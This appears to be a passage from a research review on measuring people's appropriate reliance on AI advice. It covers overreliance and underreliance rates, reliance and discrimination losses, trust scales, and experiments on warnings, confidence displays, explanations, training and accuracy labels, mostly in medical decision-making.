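| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Total agreement with the AI | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right. Group A accepts 64 right answers from the AI and rejects 4 wrong ones, so it gets 68 questions right. Group B accepts 76 right answers and rejects 16 wrong ones, so it gets 92. Both groups agree with the AI 80% of the time, which matches the AI's accuracy. But Group A follows right and wrong advice equally often, so its members can't tell the two apart, while Group B is very good at distinguishing them.

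Two rates reveal the difference:

overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Group A has 80% overreliance and 20% underreliance, while Group B has 20% overreliance and 5% underreliance. Researchers need both measures because someone who rejected all of the AI's advice would have no overreliance.

Studies need to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did in an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. But there was no clear sign that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. People overrode wrong advice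 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. An overall score can rise just because people follow more advice from an AI that is usually right.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Agreement has another weakness. If a doctor and a tool both decide that a patient needs a biopsy, the doctor may have ignored the tool completely. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this procedure in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

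relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The person who got 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, with a tool that got 80 right, could be a doctor deciding from photographs whether each patient needs a biopsy. As before, only the tool is right about 24 patients, only the doctor about 14, both about 56 and neither about 6. After seeing the tool's advice, she switches to its answer for 17 of the 24 patients where only the tool is right, so her relative AI reliance is 17 ÷ 24, or 71%. She keeps her own answer for 5 of the 14 where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 5 ÷ 14, or 36%. In total, she gets 56 + 17 + 5 = 78 patients right.

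A doctor who always followed the tool would score 100% for following correct advice and 0% for rejecting incorrect advice, and one who never followed it would score the reverse. Good judgement means scoring high on both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, quotes Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly.

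Interventions can move the two measures in opposite directions, so reporting only relative AI reliance can make a mixed result look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations listed features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with plausible differences of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss.

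### Too much reliance, or the wrong cases?

The doctor's score of 78 was lower than the tool's own, which suggests that she should have relied on it more. Yet she accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected only 7 right ones, which suggests that she relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues point out that published experiments contain the same contradiction. They attribute it to the usual definition of overreliance, which includes following any wrong answer, even if nobody could have known that it was wrong.

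Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose that, of the 38 patients on whom the doctor and the tool disagree, 20 have sharp photographs and 18 have blurred ones. The tool is right about 18 of the patients with sharp photographs but only 6 of those with blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker knows these rates but not whether the tool is right about any particular patient. The calculation takes five steps.

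1. Find the baseline, which is the better of the two scores that the tool and the doctor would get alone. Here it is 80.
2. Find the benchmark, the best score that anyone could expect from choosing between the two answers with the information available. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on sharp photographs and the doctor on blurred ones, and gets 56 + 18 + 12 = 86.
3. Compare how often each follows the tool when it disagrees with the doctor. The ideal is 20 times in 38, or 53%. The doctor did so 26 times, or 68%, so by this definition she did overrely.
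4. Work out the best score possible at the doctor's own rate of reliance. Somebody who had to follow the tool 26 times would choose all 20 sharp photographs and 6 blurred ones, and would expect to get 56 + 18 + 2 + 8 = 84.
5. Compare these scores with the doctor's actual score of 78.

The gap between 86 and 84 is the cost of following the tool too often. The gap between 84 and 78 is the cost of following it for the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues divide each by the most that combining the doctor and the tool could have gained, which is 86 − 80 = 6:

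reliance loss = (86 − 84) ÷ 6 = 0.33

discrimination loss = (84 − 78) ÷ 6 = 1.00

This method resolves the contradiction. The doctor relied on the tool slightly too much, but she scored below it mainly because she couldn't tell when to overrule it. Telling her to trust it less would correct her decisions on at most two patients, while teaching her to notice blurred photographs could correct six more. The method also doesn't penalize unavoidable errors. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts 2 of the tool's wrong answers on sharp photographs and rejects 6 of its right ones on blurred photographs, and the usual definition would count all 8 as inappropriate reliance.

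Measuring loss in correct answers also means that small mistakes in reliance count for little. If the doctor and the tool were both guessing, any rate of reliance would give about the same score, so there would be no reason to call a 90% rate too high.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams beat both the people and the AI working alone, but explanations didn't improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this caused very little of the loss in performance, nearly all of which came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

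In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the human, so the experiment could hardly have shown that people and AI do better together. But it did show that people who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, though the two groups had similar reliance losses.

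In the last experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no measure of reliance can therefore make people's judgement look worse than it is.

The hardest part of the method is finding the benchmark. The invented doctor has one clue, sharp or blurred, but a real case may be a whole page of text that appears only once in the data. In Guo and colleagues' main calculation, the ideal decision-maker learns from the same answers it is scored on. That raises the benchmark and can make people seem to have missed clues that didn't exist. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which tends to set the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions. The method also needs people's answers from before they saw the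 advice, and many workplaces don't record those.

### When is a choice an error?

Even a well-designed measure can be unfair to the people it scores. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), by Jessica Hullman and colleagues, argues that researchers can't call a choice wrong unless participants had enough information to work out, in principle, which choice was best. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the researchers will score each result, and usually how likely each possibility was before they saw the case.

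Scoring matters because the best choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a tool advises against a biopsy because there is a 10% chance of cancer, and the doctor orders one anyway. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, she is right, because the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 if she skips the biopsy and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she orders it. But an experimenter who counts only correct diagnoses will record underreliance in nine out of ten such cases.

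The starting odds matter just as much. If half of the hotel reviews in an experiment are fake, and an AI labels 80% of both fake and genuine reviews correctly, then a review it labels fake has an 80% chance of being fake. A participant who assumes that only one review in 20 is fake, as might be true of an ordinary website, would calculate that chance as 17% and overrule the AI, reasoning correctly from a false assumption that the experimenter never corrected.

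Hullman and colleagues recommend paying participants by the same rule that the researchers use to judge them. They also suggest asking for probabilities and rewarding the answers with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who is 80% sure has an expected penalty of 0.16 if they say so and 0.20 if they claim to be 100% sure. Asking for probabilities is especially useful for studying calibration because a stated probability that the tool is right, unlike a rating of 5 out of 7, can be compared directly with the tool's accuracy.

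Benk and Sokol object that experimenters can rarely supply all this for decisions that have no agreed right answer. Experimenters can then still report what people did, but they have no basis for calling it overreliance.

### Does a trust score predict reliance?

Questionnaires are cheaper to run than experiments where the correct answers are known, so a standard-setter might hope to use them instead. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested how well that would work in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from an AI, chose again, and filled in several questionnaires.

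For 146 of them, the advice differed from their first choice, so they could show reliance by switching to it. The table gives each score's correlation with switching and the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variation in switching that the score accounts for.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this health advice (the new scale) | 0.35 | 12% |
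| Jian scale | 0.24 | 6% |
| General tendency to trust technology | 0.07 | under 1% |

With so few people, the new scale's advantage over the Jian scale could be partly luck. But the order makes sense, since a question about a particular piece of advice should predict what somebody does with it better than a question about technology in general. If half of all users switched, and a questionnaire divided users into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about two-thirds of the more trusting half switched, compared with about one-third of the others. At 0.07, the shares would be 53.5% and 46.5%.

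*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a somewhat closer relationship between how much people felt they relied on an AI and how much they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so felt reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in following advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, but a trust score can't show whether they also followed bad advice less often.

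These percentages are far below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found for intentions, although the studies aren't strictly comparable. McGrath and colleagues described some systems as good and others as bad, which spreads out both trust and intentions and makes it easier to predict one from the other. In Kopka and colleagues' study, all the advice came from the same AI model. People in that study also rated their trust after deciding whether to switch, so some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice, which may have made the health scale look better than it is.

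A better questionnaire might predict more accurately whether people switch to the AI's answer, but switching is only sometimes a good idea. Groups A and B followed their AI equally often, so a trust score that perfectly predicted how often people follow advice would be the same for both, even though one group made 68 correct decisions and the other 92.

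## Which attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have worked?

Researchers have tried to improve people's reliance on AI by warning them about its mistakes, making them think before they accept advice, showing how confident the AI is, explaining its answers, and training users. They want people to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, as Group B mostly did in the invented example. Many of these methods reduce overreliance, but some also make people ignore good advice.

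### How much is there to gain?

Experience reduced automation bias in one experiment, but wrong advice still misled very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

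These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice instead of no advice, so they include the benefit that the radiologists got from correct suggestions. But wrong advice can also make people do worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the baseline.

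People often fail to use good advice, too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had physicians diagnose written cases with or without help from a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 physicians, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of its potential benefit.

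That result fits the pattern Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in 2024 when they combined 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were in making decisions, and results were significantly better in creating content.

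A method that makes everyone more cautious might have helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who relied on the AI too much when it was wrong. It would have been a poor choice for the physicians in Goh's study, who probably relied on the AI too little.

### Warnings and forced reflection

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model. They gave each of 400 online participants two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers.

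A control group got advice that recommended an answer and explained it. A second group got the same advice followed by a warning that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group's advice had red and pink highlights on words the model had generated with low probability. The last group had to work out the answer from the advice, which argued for an option without naming it or left out the final step of a calculation.

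The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right half the time. The first two columns of figures below show how often people followed advice that differed from their own first answer. The last two, calculated from those rates, show how many times in 100 disagreements people would correctly follow or ignore the advice if it were right in 50 or 80 of them.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct choices if 50 are right | Correct choices if 80 are right |
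|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 55 | 62 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 64 | 68 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57 | 54 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 61 | 59 |

All three changes made people follow less incorrect advice. Two of them, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated, also seemed to make people follow less correct advice, although those drops were small enough to be chance. If the drops were real, and people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, both methods would do more harm than good once the AI was right in 80 of 100 disagreements.

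The warning was the only change that seemed to help people distinguish good advice from bad. This is encouraging because a warning costs almost nothing to add and took people little extra time, but the result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. They compared this ratio with the control group's 12 times, across the three methods and several ways of scoring the answers, and only the warning on the logic questions produced a statistically significant improvement. The warning didn't improve discrimination on the jars. Each person also saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

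None of the methods significantly improved people's final accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have reached 62.1%.

In the jar experiment, forced reflection led people to reject almost as much additional good advice as bad. With plain advice, they moved their estimate at least slightly towards good advice 91% of the time and towards bad advice 85% of the time. When they had to do the last calculation themselves, those rates fell to 67% and 57%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Participants could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses, so they had little reason to do the arithmetic. Professionals with more at stake might respond differently.

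Forced reflection has worked better elsewhere. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they must commit to their own answer before seeing it. The combined performance of people and AI can also improve. Bo and colleagues made everybody answer first, including the control group, which they acknowledge is a form of forced reflection. Their experiment therefore tested whether extra effort helps people who have already thought about the question, and it couldn't measure the benefit of answering first.

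Social pressure can also make people rely on AI less without improving their judgement. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that a member of the team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. Everyone was paid only for correct answers, but the participants who expected a review used fewer recommendations and got fewer answers right. An employer who audits staff for automation bias could have the same effect if staff conclude that agreeing with the AI looks lazy.

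### Showing the AI's confidence

A confidence display could avoid this drawback, because it can show people which answers to doubt. An early example is the IBM Research experiment on strangers' incomes, published by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in 2020. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report that participants in the experiment were more likely to trust recommendations when the AI's confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Yet their decisions were no more accurate. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. If the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, they may replace its uncertain answers with equally bad guesses.

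The confidence scores also have to be informative. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Participants answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the other five, the AI's answer was labelled with medium confidence.

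Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers on the puzzles with helpful labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. People were more likely to accept wrong answers when the AI seemed confident and to reject right answers when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, a high or low label was helpful 8 times and misleading 7 times, so people were relying on labels that gave them almost no information.

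The 20-point gain is an optimistic estimate of the benefit of calibrated confidence. In a calibrated system, one in ten answers given with 90% confidence is wrong, whereas the helpful labels were never misleading. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, some of which may have left more room for improvement. Everyone saw labels, so the experiment can't show whether displaying confidence is better than displaying nothing.

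In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people in the United States eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web. One group saw no uncertainty display. A second saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it with a score for each argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

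| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting increased agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 6 points, but in Bo and colleagues' experiment it appeared to reduce reliance on both. The experiments differed in several ways, including that Bo and colleagues had participants answer before seeing the advice, so we can't tell which difference mattered. We therefore can't predict whether a standard that required highlighting would increase or reduce reliance.

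Part of the problem may be that both experiments based the highlights on the probability the model gave to each word as it wrote. A model may give "illness" and "disease" similar probabilities without being uncertain about the medical claim, or give high probabilities to the words of a false claim. Bo and colleagues note that people would need to understand the difference between the probability of a word and the truth of a claim to use the highlights properly.

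A different side effect of the diagram of arguments was that people checked less. Those who saw the diagram followed links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. Checking less did little measurable harm in this experiment, but it would matter more where the links usually exposed the AI's mistakes.

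Matching an AI's language to its confidence has shown more promise. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were long. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy (better calibration), and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones (better resolution). However, the study measured what people believed about the answers more than what they did with them. Hedging alone isn't enough. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

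The right amount of detail may depend on the user. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or extensive information about uncertainty. Both moderate and extensive information gave participants a more accurate picture of how the AI worked and made the task less mentally demanding, and the researchers linked these changes to more appropriate reliance. They favour the moderate amount. Their evidence is a statistical analysis of how the effects were connected, which is weaker than a direct count of good advice accepted and bad advice rejected.

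*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of them, it made no significant difference. The studies were not specific to AI, but the finding is relevant to some vendors who may fear losing customers' trust if they admit uncertainty.

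People can also learn to correct for an AI that is too confident or not confident enough. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people spent 50 rounds judging whether an AI's answers were right, and they became better at interpreting its miscalibrated confidence. The task was unusually easy to learn, because the AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that a perfect observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. Half of the participants finished within about nine minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of use, during which the AI might change. People also need feedback to learn this way, and a doctor may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

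### Explanations and stated limitations

In the 2021 law school test experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations of an AI's answers improved people's results no more than a confidence score did. This was an early setback for the idea that explanations might help people spot bad reasoning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes another experiment in which explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones.

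More recent experiments have found similar problems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 76% accurate. If that held in the experiment, they would have done much better by always following it. They relied on the AI too little, so a warning against overreliance would have been the wrong remedy.

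*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that neither of two kinds of explanation, one of them about the AI's uncertainty, affected people's confidence in their decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, that confidence averaged about 5.8 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small for anyone to tell from their confidence that they were making a mistake.

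The format of an explanation can strongly affect how well people rely on AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats on radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to the trade article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors use routinely, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A familiar format may make advice easier to accept without making its errors easier to find, whereas step-by-step reasoning gives an expert specific steps to check. People without medical training might not benefit in the same way.

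The quality of an AI's explanation matters as well as its format. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from AI. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation substantially changed how its confidence affected them. The same paper cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve reliance more when they reveal where and why an AI might fail. A fluent explanation of why the AI is right may make reliance worse.

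Developers could also describe a system's limitations before people use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with an AI that looks in photographs for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They showed 15 of the AI's predictions to each of 418 people in the UK, most of whom had no medical expertise. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it.

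The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the skin was the same. After each prediction, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was.

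Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Telling people about the limitation significantly changed how well their trust matched performance on three of the six measures, and how well their estimates of accuracy matched it on four, compared with the group that saw no examples. It did not reliably change scores on a general trust questionnaire at the end, and the examples alone had little effect. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also so closely correlated that participants may have treated them as one question.

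Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, contrary to what the researchers expected. But they never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little evidence of how often the AI's confident predictions were wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, by contrast, people improved with practice.

The set of predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust fitted the AI's performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. However, some of this effect comes from the way fit was calculated. If everyone rated every prediction 70, people whose set was 70% accurate would seem perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 90% accurate would be 20 points off, even though neither group had learned anything. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves,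 the set of predictions explained only 6.4% of the variation.

The experiment also measured judgements, not reliance. Nobody had to decide whether to see a doctor about a mole, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about the limitation would improve people's choices.

### Training and a second opinion

Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

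The physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. As with the radiologists, some of this difference reflects the help the physicians would have received from correct advice.

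All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they receive AI training. But such training might help them use good advice without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

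Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose making calibrated trust an explicit aim of school lessons on machine learning. Pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw their rules as a decision tree and then program it, so that they understand how such a system can go wrong. The proposal still needs a test of whether pupils later make better decisions with AI.

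Physicians already trained in AI may still benefit from help when making decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Again there were six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

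The physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is among the most useful results so far because the trial tested professionals and measured the quality of their diagnoses instead of their trust. It also used a newer model than most of the other experiments. But the published summary gives only an overall score and doesn't separate the cases with right advice from those with wrong advice. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, physicians could improve that score just by becoming more suspicious of all of them.

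The invented scores below illustrate the danger. Suppose the lights made physicians doubt all advice, so that they did slightly worse when the advice was right and much better when it was wrong.

| | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Average if half the advice is wrong | Average if 5% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lights | 85 | 57 | 71.0 | 83.6 |
| With the lights | 80 | 77 | 78.5 | 79.9 |

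The lights would raise the average by 7.5 points in the trial but lower it by 3.7 points in a hospital where 5% of the advice was wrong. Qazi and colleagues designed the lights to prevent such a drop by directing attention to doubtful cases, and they may well have succeeded. The scores for each kind of case would show whether they did.

How well the lights work in practice also depends on whether the other models detect the error. They may easily detect one that a researcher has inserted, but a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself could be harder to catch, because models trained on similar material may share it. If they do, the light would be green and make the wrong advice more persuasive.

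The same problem of unrealistic errors affects most of this research. Bo, Fregosi, Villavicencio, Qazi and their respective colleagues all made half of the AI's answers wrong in at least part of their experiments. This gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but it also gives participants good reason to stay alert, whereas someone whose AI is wrong once in 50 answers may stop checking. The language-model experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues also used online participants and models that OpenAI has since replaced. A newer model wouldn't necessarily have changed the results, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, but its mistakes might be harder to spot.

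AI can also check a human expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a simulated meeting with a university adviser who helped them plan their courses. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course choice. The adviser either worked without AI, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI that monitored the meeting and stepped in automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

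People trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return when the adviser made mistakes, but they didn't trust the AI more when it caught one. It made no significant difference whether the adviser had asked for the check or the AI had stepped in by itself.

It is reasonable to trust an adviser less after a mistake, and one correction is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. But a student deciding whether to come back should care mainly about how well the adviser and the AI perform together, and they had produced a valid schedule. Kim and colleagues measured trust and intentions after a single meeting, so they couldn't test whether students would, after several, distinguish the pair's performance from their trust in each member. For a university that wants fewer scheduling errors, the AI check could be worthwhile even if students never give it credit.

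## What trial would show that a standard works?

No published trial appears to have tested whether an AI standard makes people's reliance on AI more appropriate. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring how AI standards affect trust or innovation. Lane proposes borrowing methods from the evaluation of social programmes, which nobody had yet applied to AI standards. People often treat a published standard as an achievement in itself, and some suggested measures of success only count certified products. Counting them doesn't show whether a doctor who sees the certificate makes better diagnoses.

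Suppose a standard requires every AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions to carry a label stating its tested accuracy. A trial would test the claim that the label makes doctors distinguish more sharply between good and poor tools and, as a result, diagnose more patients correctly. The claim is wrong if the label changes doctors' reliance on both kinds of tool by about the same amount, or if diagnoses don't improve.

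### A good tool and a poor one

The simplest design has two tools and two versions of each, one with the label and one without. Researchers assign doctors at random to the four combinations and record how often they use the tool's answer instead of their own. What matters is the gap between reliance on the good tool and reliance on the poor one:

calibration effect = gap with the standard − gap without it

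In the invented results below, the good tool is right for 80 patients in 100, the poor one for 40, and doctors working alone for 60. The calculation assumes that doctors follow right and wrong answers equally often.

| | Good tool followed | Poor tool followed | Gap | Correct with good tool | Correct with poor tool | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 72% | 49% | 60.5% |
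| Label that persuades | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 75% | 46% | 60.5% |
| Label that calibrates | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 74% | 53% | 63.5% |

The persuasive label raises reliance on both tools by 15 points, so its calibration effect is zero. It helps patients whose doctors have the good tool and harms patients whose doctors have the poor tool by the same amount. The calibrating label has a calibration effect of 30 points and adds three correct diagnoses per 100 patients. A trial that included only the good tool would have led to the wrong choice of label, because with that tool the persuasive label gives 75 correct diagnoses and the calibrating label gives 74.

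These averages are for a market where the two tools are equally common. If nine tools in ten were good, the persuasive label would give 72.1 correct diagnoses per 100 and the calibrating one 71.9, compared with 69.7 for no label. When nearly all tools are good, encouraging people to use them works about as well as helping people choose. Researchers therefore need to know how common poor tools are before they can say how much a label would help.

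The gap can also widen while people still rely far too much on the poor tool. Suppose doctors with the label followed the good tool 95% of the time and the poor one 60%. The gap would again be 35 points, but doctors with the poor tool would get 48 diagnoses right, one fewer than without the label. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that the most common test of calibration has this weakness, because it checks whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one, but not whether they trust either the right amount. A trial should report both levels of reliance as well as the gap, and compare them with the best policy available. Here, the best policy for a doctor who knows only each tool's overall accuracy is to always follow the good tool and never the poor one.

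If the label gives separate figures for sharp and blurred photographs, researchers can do the same subtraction within a single tool. They would check whether the label widens the gap between how much people rely on the tool's answers about sharp photographs and how much they rely on its answers about blurred ones.

### The closest experiment so far

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) varied both the real accuracy of a simulated AI system and whether people were told it, though it tested a bare accuracy figure and not a standard. In the study, 645 people without medical training looked for cancer in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a tumour that the researchers had added. The AI system drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, it correctly marked 4, 8 or 10 of the 12 cancers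 (33%, 67% or 83%). The researchers told half of these groups the figure in advance. Another group worked without AI.

People missed fewer cancers when the system was more accurate, but disclosing its accuracy made no measurable difference to how many they missed. The difference in misses between good and poor systems was almost the same with and without disclosure, so the calibration effect on misses was close to zero. Disclosure caused more false alarms with the 33% and 67% systems, but not with the 83% one. Overall, it made people slightly worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

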